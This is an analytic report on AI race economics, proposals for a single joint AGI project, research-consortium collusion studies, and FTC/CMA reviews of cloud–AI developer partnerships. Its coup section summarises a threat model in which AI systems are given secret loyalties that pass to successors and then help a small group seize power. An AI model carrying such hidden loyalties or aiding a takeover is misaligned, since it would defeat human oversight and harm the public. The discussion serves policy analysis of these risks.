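Companies can agree to be careful without merging, and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe five conditions that make this more likely. A company is more willing to take care if it trusts its rivals to do the same, if all of them gain a lot when everyone is careful, and if all of them lose a lot when nobody is. It is also more willing if it would lose little by being the only careful company and gain little by being the only careless one.

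Suppose two companies each expect to earn $10 billion if both are careful and $4 billion if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns $2 billion and its careless rival earns $12 billion. Each company then earns $2 billion more by being careless, whatever the other does, so trusting its rival to be careful doesn't give it a financial reason to be careful too.

Now suppose customers avoid a company that is visibly less careful than its rival, so the careless company gets only $9 billion. Being careful then pays for a company that thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If those customers also bring the careful company an extra $1 billion, a chance of just over one-half is enough. Independent testing could help produce both changes by showing customers how careful each company is.

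Askell and colleagues argue that close competition makes cooperation harder, which fits the race model's result for small gaps. One remedy they cite is the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. In the race model, the leader could be fully careful if its rival kept this promise. The promise is most valuable when the two are close, but that is also when OpenAI would give up the most by keeping it.

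The number of competitors also matters in more recent models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

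In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market below the critical size it also makes AGI safer. This suggests that a compute shortage does not necessarily make companies more careful. A partnership that brings in money or chips could lower the risk in a market with few competitors but raise it in a crowded one.

The models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly promises to go slower, its rivals should slow down too. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that when one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three follow the same limit. The starting figure of 75% comes from a scenario,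 not a measurement, so the differences between these probabilities are more informative than their exact values. If the starting probability is 25%, a common limit still reduces it to about 4%.

In this model, a joint promise to devote more compute to safety makes the laboratories speed up, just as better safety methods do. The risk still falls substantially, from 75% to 54%, if all three raise safety's share of their compute from 5% to 25%. The same paper applies this result to the White House accord, which requires audits but does not restrict speed. However, the model assumes the increase in safety compute, which an audit requirement would not necessarily produce.

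### Would a single project end the race?

If a race with fewer competitors is safer, a single joint project might be safest. Brundage, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, argues for a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. The name refers to the European physics laboratory that many states fund together. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. Brundage is not certain that this is the right plan but thinks it deserves serious consideration.

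Not every project with this name would end a race. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes a European version with one centre for researchers, up to five for compute, and some private funding, open to like-minded countries outside the EU. Unless American and Chinese developers joined or stopped, it would be one more competitor. Even so, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters, partly by encouraging private firms to take more care. That benefit would come from the project's caution, which has little to do with pooling.

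A joint project ends the race only if nobody outside it can build comparable systems. Its members might be able to prevent this by controlling the AI supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that many steps in the chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods it uses for comparison has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Control over a few suppliers would be less effective if rivals already had large stocks of chips or could make their own.

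Even without rivals, a joint project reduces risk only if it uses the time it gains for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the AI systems at each level for safety research before stronger ones replace them. A joint project could also shorten that time by pooling compute. Its supporters must therefore assume that the people in charge would slow down near the dangerous point, even though they won support for the project by promising to reach it first.

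In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that combining the Western projects would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also leads companies to examine each other's models and to publish safety research to look responsible, and a merger would remove these benefits.

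The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooled compute might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause. But China might combine its own projects, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the rivalry would intensify. They would change their minds if China lacked the compute to respond.

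Enmity may be higher between states than between companies. Two American companies live under the same laws, and either could survive the other's success, but a state may see losing to a rival as much worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A national project could therefore end a race between companies but intensify a more hostile one between states. A project that included both countries would avoid this problem, but they would have to trust each other enough to set it up.

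Security is another argument for a single project. Thieves would have fewer organisations to break into, and the government could concentrate its protection on one. However, the project would be a more valuable target, and if it had enough staff and buildings, it could be as hard to guard as several smaller ones. The government might also be able to protect several companies just as well. Hadshar and Davidson, who acknowledge that they are not experts on this question, think that a model would be harder to steal from a single project but that China would put more effort into stealing it. They are therefore more confident that a single project would improve security against less capable thieves.

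### Who would control the project?

Hadshar and Davidson think a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, although they call this conclusion very uncertain. Rival developers have the knowledge to spot wrongdoing at a competitor and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models at reasonable prices, which gives other people access to advanced AI. A single project would face neither check and would probably work more closely with the government, so the project and the government would be less able to restrain each other.

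*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an extreme case of this concern. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that outperform human experts could replace these people and obey one person. The head of a developer could also order AI systems to build secret loyalties into their successors. Those successors might pass the loyalties on to later systems, until some of the disloyal systems controlled weapons. Small forces have carried out coups before, so a plotter might not need to control the whole army.

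Davidson and colleagues judge the risk to be significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier AI. Outsiders would have no comparable systems with which to find a hidden loyalty or resist a takeover. But they still see a serious risk with several projects, and they do not rule out a merger. They advise governments to avoid one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. (Davidson and Hadshar wrote both works, so the second is not independent support for the first.)

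Safeguards might reduce the danger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and that the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But they worry that a monopoly, unlike a company that needs customers, would share its products only while the rules required it. A powerful project might get the rules changed. The case against a single project is therefore weaker where courts and legislatures could still enforce such rules.

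The choice also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a single project halves that risk but raises the chance that a small group seizes power from 2% to 10%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, it falls by five percentage points while the risk of a power grab rises by eight, so separate projects are safer. If it starts at 30%, it falls by 15 points, so the single project is safer. The break-even point is 16%.

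Hadshar and Davidson estimate the probability of catastrophe from AI with unintended goals at below 10%, and say their conclusion could change if it were higher. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, but also the scenario in which a race at full speed carries a 75% risk. These figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they vary enough to reverse the answer to whether one joint project would be safer.

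Sharing control between countries would make it harder for one government to misuse the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether AI might improve so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. In that case, states outside the project would have no say, and those inside would depend on the voting rights they had negotiated at the start. A consortium of democracies might be less prone to a coup than a national project but still look like a threat to China.

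### Between one project and many

Some designs try to get the safety benefits of a joint project without giving it a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson describe a central project that would only do the initial training and safety testing of models. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would leave independent experts in place, but that body could become a target for political control.

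*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, goes further in keeping developers separate. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, both countries verify the deal and developers publish their frontier research. Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that none builds an overwhelming lead. If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the compute built under it.

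In the 2013 race model, the danger is greatest when rivals are equally capable (Δ = 0), because the leader then takes no precautions if there is any enmity. The plan avoids that result only if the limits on speed hold and published research prevents anyone from pulling ahead in secret. It therefore relies much more on verification than a single project would, but it spreads power more widely.

The plan also relies on governments to keep their commitments. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, critics worry that the United States and China could start with this plan and switch to a more authoritarian version. A defender replies that the alternatives have the same weakness, and that this plan at least gives frontier AI to more companies and countries and lets the public see more of their work.

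## Experiments and past research consortia: does cooperation spread to prices and output?

The models of joint research described earlier assume that the partners still compete when they sell their products. Economists have tested this assumption by paying students to run imaginary companies and by comparing real companies inside and outside research consortia.

### Laboratory experiments

Rivals may find it hard to cooperate even on research. Suetens (2003), in *Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets*, let some pairs of participants talk before choosing how much research to do. Pairs settled on the amount that was best for both only if they could talk and each participant's research fully benefited the other. In an experiment that Suetens published in 2005, binding contracts produced cooperation whether or not either participant's research benefited the other. The participants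 did not sell anything, however, so the experiment could not test for collusion.

Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, added a market in which 114 students at Tilburg University formed 57 pairs of competing sellers. They set a price in each of 35 rounds, and every five rounds they chose how much to invest in cutting their costs. Each student kept the same anonymous partner throughout and earned between €11.50 and €30.50, depending on profits. Some pairs could sign a binding contract to invest equal amounts, but no pair could make an agreement about prices. For some pairs, an investment cut only the investor's costs (a spillover of 0), and for the rest it cut both sellers' costs equally (a spillover of 1).

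The benefit of joint research depends largely on whether the firms keep competing on price. In Suetens's model with full spillovers, joint research raises the combined gain to customers and firms by 7% if prices stay competitive. If the firms also collude fully on price, the combined gain is 12% lower than with no cooperation.

To measure collusion, Suetens used a scale on which 0 is the price competing firms would charge and 1 is the price that maximises their joint profit. The averages were:

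| Spillover | Contracts unavailable | Contracts available, none signed | Contract signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Full | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.41 |

Collusion was about twice as high among pairs with a contract as among pairs that could not make one. With no spillovers and the amount of research that theory predicts, a rise in collusion from 0.21 to 0.49 would raise the price from about 97 to 112.

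The pairs chose whether to sign, so the more cooperative pairs may have both signed more contracts and charged higher prices. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 20 pairs that signed only some of the time colluded more when they had a contract. But these pairs may have signed when trust between them was already high.

We can avoid this problem by comparing all the pairs that had access to contracts, whether or not they signed one, with all the pairs that did not. With no spillovers, access to contracts left the amount of research almost unchanged, but the average price was 103 instead of 94. With full spillovers, pairs with access did much more research, which cut unit costs by a further 13.6. The average price was 93.5 in both groups, so the sellers kept the whole saving, whereas competing firms would have passed on about 10 of it to customers.

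Some of the collusion was probably strategic, since it declined in the last round, when the students had no later profits to protect. Suetens also ran a version in which 30 other students changed partners every five rounds. These students colluded less overall, but still more with a contract than without one.

Suetens considers this effect a minimum because managers of real companies have many more chances to meet and talk. But the experiment had only two sellers, which makes collusion easier, and having them set prices may do so too. Suetens and Potters (2025) reviewed earlier experiments in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* and found that participants often colluded more when they chose prices than when they chose quantities.

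There are still few experiments on AI races, and the race game described earlier does not show whether cooperation on safety would spread to prices. An experiment like Suetens's could test this by letting some pairs of participants sign a safety contract, then recording what they charge and how quickly they release new models.

### SEMATECH: less spending on research

In 1987, after losing market share to Japanese companies, 14 American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve how they made chips. The US government paid about half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members could still do their own research.

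In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) examined whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending. Members might spend more if it committed them to work that benefits the whole industry, or less if sharing results saved them from duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members using data on 71 US companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 members. They allowed for lasting differences between companies, industry-wide changes and each company's age.

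Membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. Members' spending still rose, from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. Irwin and Klenow estimated the reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

They concluded that members were acquiring the same knowledge for less money. That is plausible, but members would also have spent less if they did less research and learned less. The productivity estimates might have shown which explanation was right, but they were too imprecise. Companies also did not join at random. If those that joined were already going to increase their research more slowly, the comparison would wrongly attribute the slower growth to SEMATECH.

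Flamm and Wang (2003) raised a more basic objection in *SEMATECH Revisited*. They could not reproduce many of Irwin and Klenow's results from the same data. The original article had swapped its research-to-sales and research-to-assets figures. One estimate, a fall of about one percentage point, came out at 0.01 of a point. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips, so they were a poor comparison group.

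Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates remained imprecise and changed with the choice of companies and years. They still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they rejected the inference that it must have done so by removing duplication. Shared research can also make a company's own projects more worthwhile and lead it to start new ones.

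After SEMATECH's government subsidy ended in 1996, its members paid more than they had before. This is good evidence that they benefited from the consortium, though not that their customers did.

Smaller companies had more reason to complain. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million would have paid 2%, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford to join. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with SEMATECH's help also had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. SEMATECH suspended this rule in 1991 after non-members and the equipment makers protested.

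A joint AI testing programme that gave only its members early access to tests could put other developers at a similar disadvantage.

### Japanese consortia: which ones worked

Japanese consortia seem to have had the opposite effect on spending. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and were more productive at it. So the SEMATECH result, even if correct, is not a general rule.

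In a later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara asked which consortia worked best. They had usable data on about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. For each, they counted patents in its field before, during and after the project, for members and for similar companies that had not joined. A simple comparison suggested that members gained a lot, but a stricter one that allowed for each company's usual level of patenting in the field put the gain at only about 5%.

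Results were better when members worked on similar technologies, as the theory of spillovers predicts, and when the research was basic rather than applied. They were somewhat worse when members sold competing products. In one estimate, a consortium whose members were one standard deviation closer in technology than average produced about 14% more patents. A similar increase in product competition was associated with about 8% fewer patents, but this effect disappeared in some other tests. Larger budgets made little difference, perhaps partly because the researchers could not measure budgets well.

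These findings give some support to joint basic safety research. Frontier developers use similar technology, which should help them learn from one another. But they also sell competing products, a combination the Japanese government often avoided by bringing together companies that were not direct rivals.

The timing of the patents suggests that members held some discoveries back. Their patenting advantage over non-members levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many of the projects were ending, and then grew again. Many consortia owned the patents from their joint research, so a company could gain by waiting until the project was over to patent a discovery itself. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that this happened, although companies may also have needed time to build on what they had learned. AI companies that agree to share safety findings would have a similar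 reason to delay sharing those with commercial value.

Selection is the main difficulty here too. Companies with strong research were more likely to join, and the government may have picked fields that were about to grow. Comparing members with non-members accounts for growth across a whole field, but it does not solve the problem if companies joined just as their own research was about to improve.

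### Ventures between direct competitors

*Collusion Through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) uses market shares to test whether research ventures lead to collusion. A venture that lowers its members' costs lets them sell more, so they gain market share. If the members collude, they sell less to raise prices, and they lose some customers to companies outside the venture. A fall in the members' market share is therefore a sign of collusion.

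A 2010 working paper covers 785 ventures that American companies registered between 1985 and 1999 under a law that gave such ventures milder antitrust treatment. Companies in ventures without direct competitors gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years. Those in ventures with direct competitors had no clear change in share on average.

The effect varied widely around that average. Many companies belonged to several ventures, so Duso and his colleagues measured the share of each company's direct competitors that it met across all its ventures. In the quarter of cases with the most contact, that share averaged 39%. Membership reduced these companies' market share by 2.8 percentage points, a sizeable loss given their average share of 16%. According to the paper, collusion becomes a problem when a company meets 18% of its direct competitors through ventures.

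A competition authority that looked at one venture at a time could miss such a network. In 1999 the oil company Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors through its ventures, but no more than 5 through any single one.

The paper finds no loss of market share in large ventures between companies that did not compete. This makes it less likely that companies in large networks lost market share simply because large ventures are hard to run. It is harder to rule out that companies joined more ventures because they were already losing market share. The researchers tried to correct for this by using each company's size and earlier patents to predict whether it would join. This correction works only if size and earlier patents have no other effect on later market share. The industries in the data were also broad, with a median of 34 companies per industry, so some companies counted as competitors may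 have sold quite different products.

Helland and Sovinsky (who then published as Goeree) instead used a change in the law. Duso and colleagues report that US authorities strengthened their leniency programme in 1993. Such programmes reduce or cancel the penalty for a company that confesses to collusion, so each member of a cartel has more reason to fear that another will confess. The change should not have affected ventures that existed only for research, but fewer companies joined ventures after it, which suggests that some had been using them to collude. Anything else that made ventures less attractive around 1993 could also explain the drop, but the result is useful because it does not depend on market shares.

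Together with Suetens's experiment, these studies are fairly strong evidence that joint research can lead to collusion, but much weaker evidence that it usually does.

### How far the results carry to AI

Unlike some studies of self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power, none of these studies measured accidents. They provide more evidence about how much cooperation harms customers than about how it affects safety.

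That harm could be large in AI because there are so few leading companies. If eight developers compete at the frontier and three of them set up a standards body, each of the three meets two of its seven rivals there, or 29%, well above the 18% threshold in the American study. That threshold comes from industries with many more companies, so it is not a reliable limit for AI, but it suggests that authorities should consider all the links between developers together.

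The students in Suetens's experiment signed contracts that fixed how much each would invest, much as developers might promise to spend a set share of their compute on safety. A company that warns a rival about a new attack makes no such commitment, so the experiment is weaker evidence that sharing warnings would raise prices.

Rapid change should make collusion harder to sustain. A developer that expects to gain a decisive lead within a year has little future cooperation to protect, much like a student in the last round of an experiment. Unfortunately, it also has less reason to keep a promise to be careful.

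Customers and rivals can see a company's prices much more easily than how well it has tested a model. In the experiment, each student saw the other's investment and price and could respond to both. But an AI company could quickly match a rival's price cut and might never learn that the rival had skipped a safety test. A partnership could therefore keep prices high while its members neglected the safety work they had promised. Independent evaluators would reduce this danger if they reported on each company's tests without revealing its commercial plans.

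Higher prices would not necessarily make AI safer, since companies could spend the extra profit on training stronger models sooner. A pacing agreement might reduce the pressure to race, but its members would probably lose customers to developers outside it, as cartel members do. A fall in AI companies' market share could therefore mean either that they were colluding against their customers or that they were taking more care.

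Savings like those that Irwin and Klenow attributed to SEMATECH could also be risky in safety work, because AI companies that replace their separate tests with one joint test are more likely to all miss the same problem. They could avoid this by funding basic research together and continuing to design their own tests.

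## Official investigations: what cloud companies get from AI developers

When a cloud company invests in an AI developer, much of the money comes back as payment for compute. The cloud company may also get a share of the developer's revenue, a say in its decisions and early access to its models. Most of these terms are confidential, so economists cannot study them as they studied SEMATECH. Competition authorities can demand the documents, and US and British authorities both examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

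The most detailed account is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In January 2024 the commission ordered all five companies to answer questions and hand over documents, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024. The staff removed many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that "at least one" cloud company had a certain right but not which one.

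### How the money moves

The staff compiled these figures from public reports up to January 2025:

| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the developer | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. It also promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. That figure excludes anything Anthropic promised in return for Amazon's second $4 billion.

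FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends $3 billion of it on the investor's compute. If that compute costs $2 billion to provide, the investor has paid only $3 billion for a $4 billion stake. It can also report $3 billion of sales. But if it could have sold the same compute to someone else for $3 billion, the stake really cost the full $4 billion. The arrangement is therefore a bargain for the investor only when it has spare capacity or wins a customer it would not otherwise have had.

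One cloud company said publicly that its investment and its customer's spending commitment were separate and negotiated by different teams. The FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. One company listed a large spending commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another reasoned that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money. Its reasoning gives further grounds to doubt that hold-up fully explains these deals.

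Developers accepted these terms because they needed a lot of compute. Amodei said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost per model to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The partnerships gave developers discounts, some much larger than certain discounts that cloud companies advertise. The staff could not tell whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good prices.

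### What the investor gets besides money

The cloud companies gained several kinds of influence. At least one could advise its partner's management, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's parent non-profit until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Some contracts also restricted how developers could sell their models. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on the investor's cloud as good as those it sold directly, and it could not release new models on its own service first. Such a clause protects the investor's cloud business even if the investor has no part in running the developer.

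The investors also received models, details of training methods and confidential financial data from their partners, and one cloud company saw weekly revenue trends. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Another planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. The developers, in turn, got help from the cloud companies' engineers, and at least one sought access to data from its partner's products.

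Cloud companies also used the partnerships to improve their chips. Developers tested new designs and suggested changes, and one company estimated that this had given it more performance for the price. Another cloud company wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. Knowing what developers would need next, which one company called a "multi-year crystal ball", also helped cloud companies plan data centres.

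### What the FTC did not conclude

The staff named three possible harms. Cloud companies might favour their partners when compute is scarce, developers might find it hard to leave, and investors might use confidential information to build competing products.

Some evidence supports each. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed compute in short bursts and could not sign long contracts. Some developers waited months for chips. But chips were scarce everywhere, so a start-up might have waited just as long without the partnerships. The staff also did not know whether the shortage at that company had continued.

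The evidence on switching clouds is more specific. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips can't switch clouds without also switching chips. It may also have to rewrite the software that controls the chips.

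The commissioners agreed to publish the report but disagreed about its discussion of future harm. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication because the company documents added useful detail. He objected to the chapter on possible harms because the commission had studied only three partnerships for about a year, and he advised readers to skip that chapter or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". He also thought AI might be the most significant challenge yet to big technology companies' dominance, and wanted the commission to make sure those companies did not control the challengers.

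Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined his objection but said the findings left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a significant role in shaping AI markets. She suggested a later study might examine whether contracts between these companies restrict what AI products let people say.

Their objection to the predictions is fair, and the staff wrote that they had not analysed the effect on competition. The objection does not affect the account of the contracts, which rests largely on the companies' own documents. No one in this study investigated whether the partnerships made AI safer.

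### How British law tests for influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether each partnership counted as a merger that it could review. Under British law, an investor only has to gain *material influence* over another company, the ability to affect its commercial policy, and does not have to buy it. The two higher levels of influence are *de facto control*, the ability to determine that policy, and a *controlling interest*, outright voting control. Moving up a level can also count as a merger.

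The CMA needs to show more than influence before it can act on a deal. In the two Anthropic cases, the developer also had to have UK sales above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act once a deal is complete and the main facts are public.

*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were too low and the CMA found no product that met the 25% test. Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. CCIA (2024), an industry group that counts Amazon among its members, had argued that a minority investor without exclusive rights could not materially influence Anthropic. The CMA did not endorse that argument, and said that consultation rights and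 compute contracts could contribute to material influence in some circumstances.

The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no voting rights, it had no seat on the board, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic bought more compute from Amazon than from Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. Internal documents showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, but mostly about technical matters.

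The CMA learned of Google's consultation rights only by chance, in April 2024, during the inquiry into Amazon. The rights were in a private side letter, first signed in October 2022, so an authority that relied on public announcements would have missed them.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was closer. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, as Microsoft acknowledged, and that this influence was now strong. But the CMA did not think it had grown into control. OpenAI had found new investors, signed a deal with Apple and obtained compute elsewhere, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership, but it stressed that this did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

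OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft used that hold. OpenAI was negotiating new terms with Microsoft around that time, so it had a reason to emphasise its dependence. However, the CMA found support for the later account in Microsoft's internal documents.

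The outcome shows a weakness in the rules: an investor that buys influence early and keeps it at the same level can avoid review altogether. When Microsoft gained its influence over OpenAI in 2019, the CMA saw no reason to investigate, because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK and the industry was young. By the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline to investigate had passed, and the CMA could act only if Microsoft's influence had turned into control.

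Scrutiny may still have affected the partnership. The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023 and announced its decision in March 2025, according to the timeline in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Between those dates, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board and loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. The CMA relied partly on the looser exclusivity when it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. But OpenAI also needed more compute than it was getting, so Microsoft might have loosened its exclusivity without any investigation.

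### Power without votes

Sam Altman's dismissal shows how one company can influence another without voting rights. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's parent non-profit removed him as chief executive. Microsoft learned of this less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired Altman to run a new research laboratory, and it then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. A large majority of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He returned within days, and most of the board was replaced.

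That threat was credible because Microsoft had both the compute and the legal rights to continue OpenAI's work. In an interview that the FTC staff quote, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that Microsoft could carry on even "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow". The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but did not drive events, since OpenAI's executives and staff organised the petition themselves. It added that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

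This matters for safety because some developers rely on an unusual board to put their mission before profit. Such a board can overrule managers only if it can survive their departure. Whether or not the board's decision in this case was right, surviving is much harder when a partner holds a licence to the technology and can employ the whole staff.

Supplying compute also gave Microsoft less visible forms of influence over OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control of that supply. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product by buying ordinary access to OpenAI's models.

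### Why control matters more than the size of the stake

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Companies with 20% and 30% of a market contribute 400 + 900 = 1,300 points. A merger between them would raise this to 50² = 2,500, an increase of 1,200. Under the US merger guidelines of 2023, a rise of more than 100 points in an already concentrated market is a warning sign.

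In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop adapted this index to cases where one company owns only part of another. Suppose an investor with 20% of the market owns a share k of a developer with 30%. If the stake is silent, meaning that it brings no influence, the developer competes as before. But the investor now loses something when it takes a customer from the developer, because it owns part of the developer's profit. This adds

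k × 20 × 30

to the index, or 162 points for a 27% stake.

Now suppose that the investor also controls the developer. It keeps all of its own profit but only 27% of the developer's, so it would sacrifice up to $3.70 of the developer's profit to gain $1 for itself. It might raise the developer's prices to drive customers to its own product. The addition becomes

(k + 1/k) × 20 × 30

which is about 2,384 points, almost twice the effect of a full merger. A company that owned all of the developer would bear the whole loss and so have less reason to damage it.

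Most investors have some influence but not full control. Let g be the investor's weight in the developer's decisions, and suppose the other owners act together and care only about the developer's profit. The 1/k in the formula then becomes g / [gk + (1 − g)(1 − k)]. For the same 27% stake, the results are:

| Investor's weight in the developer's decisions | Points added |
|---|---|
| None | 162 |
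| 27%, in proportion to its stake | 429 |
| 50% | 762 |
| 100% | 2,384 |

Raising a silent stake from 27% to 49% would increase the addition only from 162 to 294. Keeping the stake at 27% but giving the investor half the control would increase it from 162 to 762.

These market shares are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the companies sell similar products and compete by choosing how much to produce. It also leaves out directors' duties to other shareholders. The largest figure is therefore an extreme case, especially since the CMA found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The index also does not cover a cloud company's power to withhold compute, which could hurt even developers in which it has no stake.

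In Britain, the CMA asks whether the investor can influence the developer, but the calculation shows that even a stake without influence can weaken the investor's own incentive to compete with the developer. A share of revenue has a similar effect. Press reports say that Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, though neither company has confirmed it. If so, Microsoft loses $20 a month in payments when it wins a customer who was paying OpenAI $100 a month.

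### The deals since 2025

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has since loosened in stages. In January 2025 its exclusive right to supply new compute became, for most purposes, a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere if Microsoft did not meet its needs. The change allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a joint venture with the investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The partners planned to spend an initial $100 billion on US data centres for OpenAI. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* puts the whole project at $500 billion.

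In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their agreement. Microsoft (2025) announced that it owned about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also gained the right to develop AGI alone or with others.

That promise is about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by the end of 2024, so OpenAI must get most of the money from customers and other investors. Circular spending, in which OpenAI returns Microsoft's money to it, helped start the relationship but can explain only a small part of its present size.

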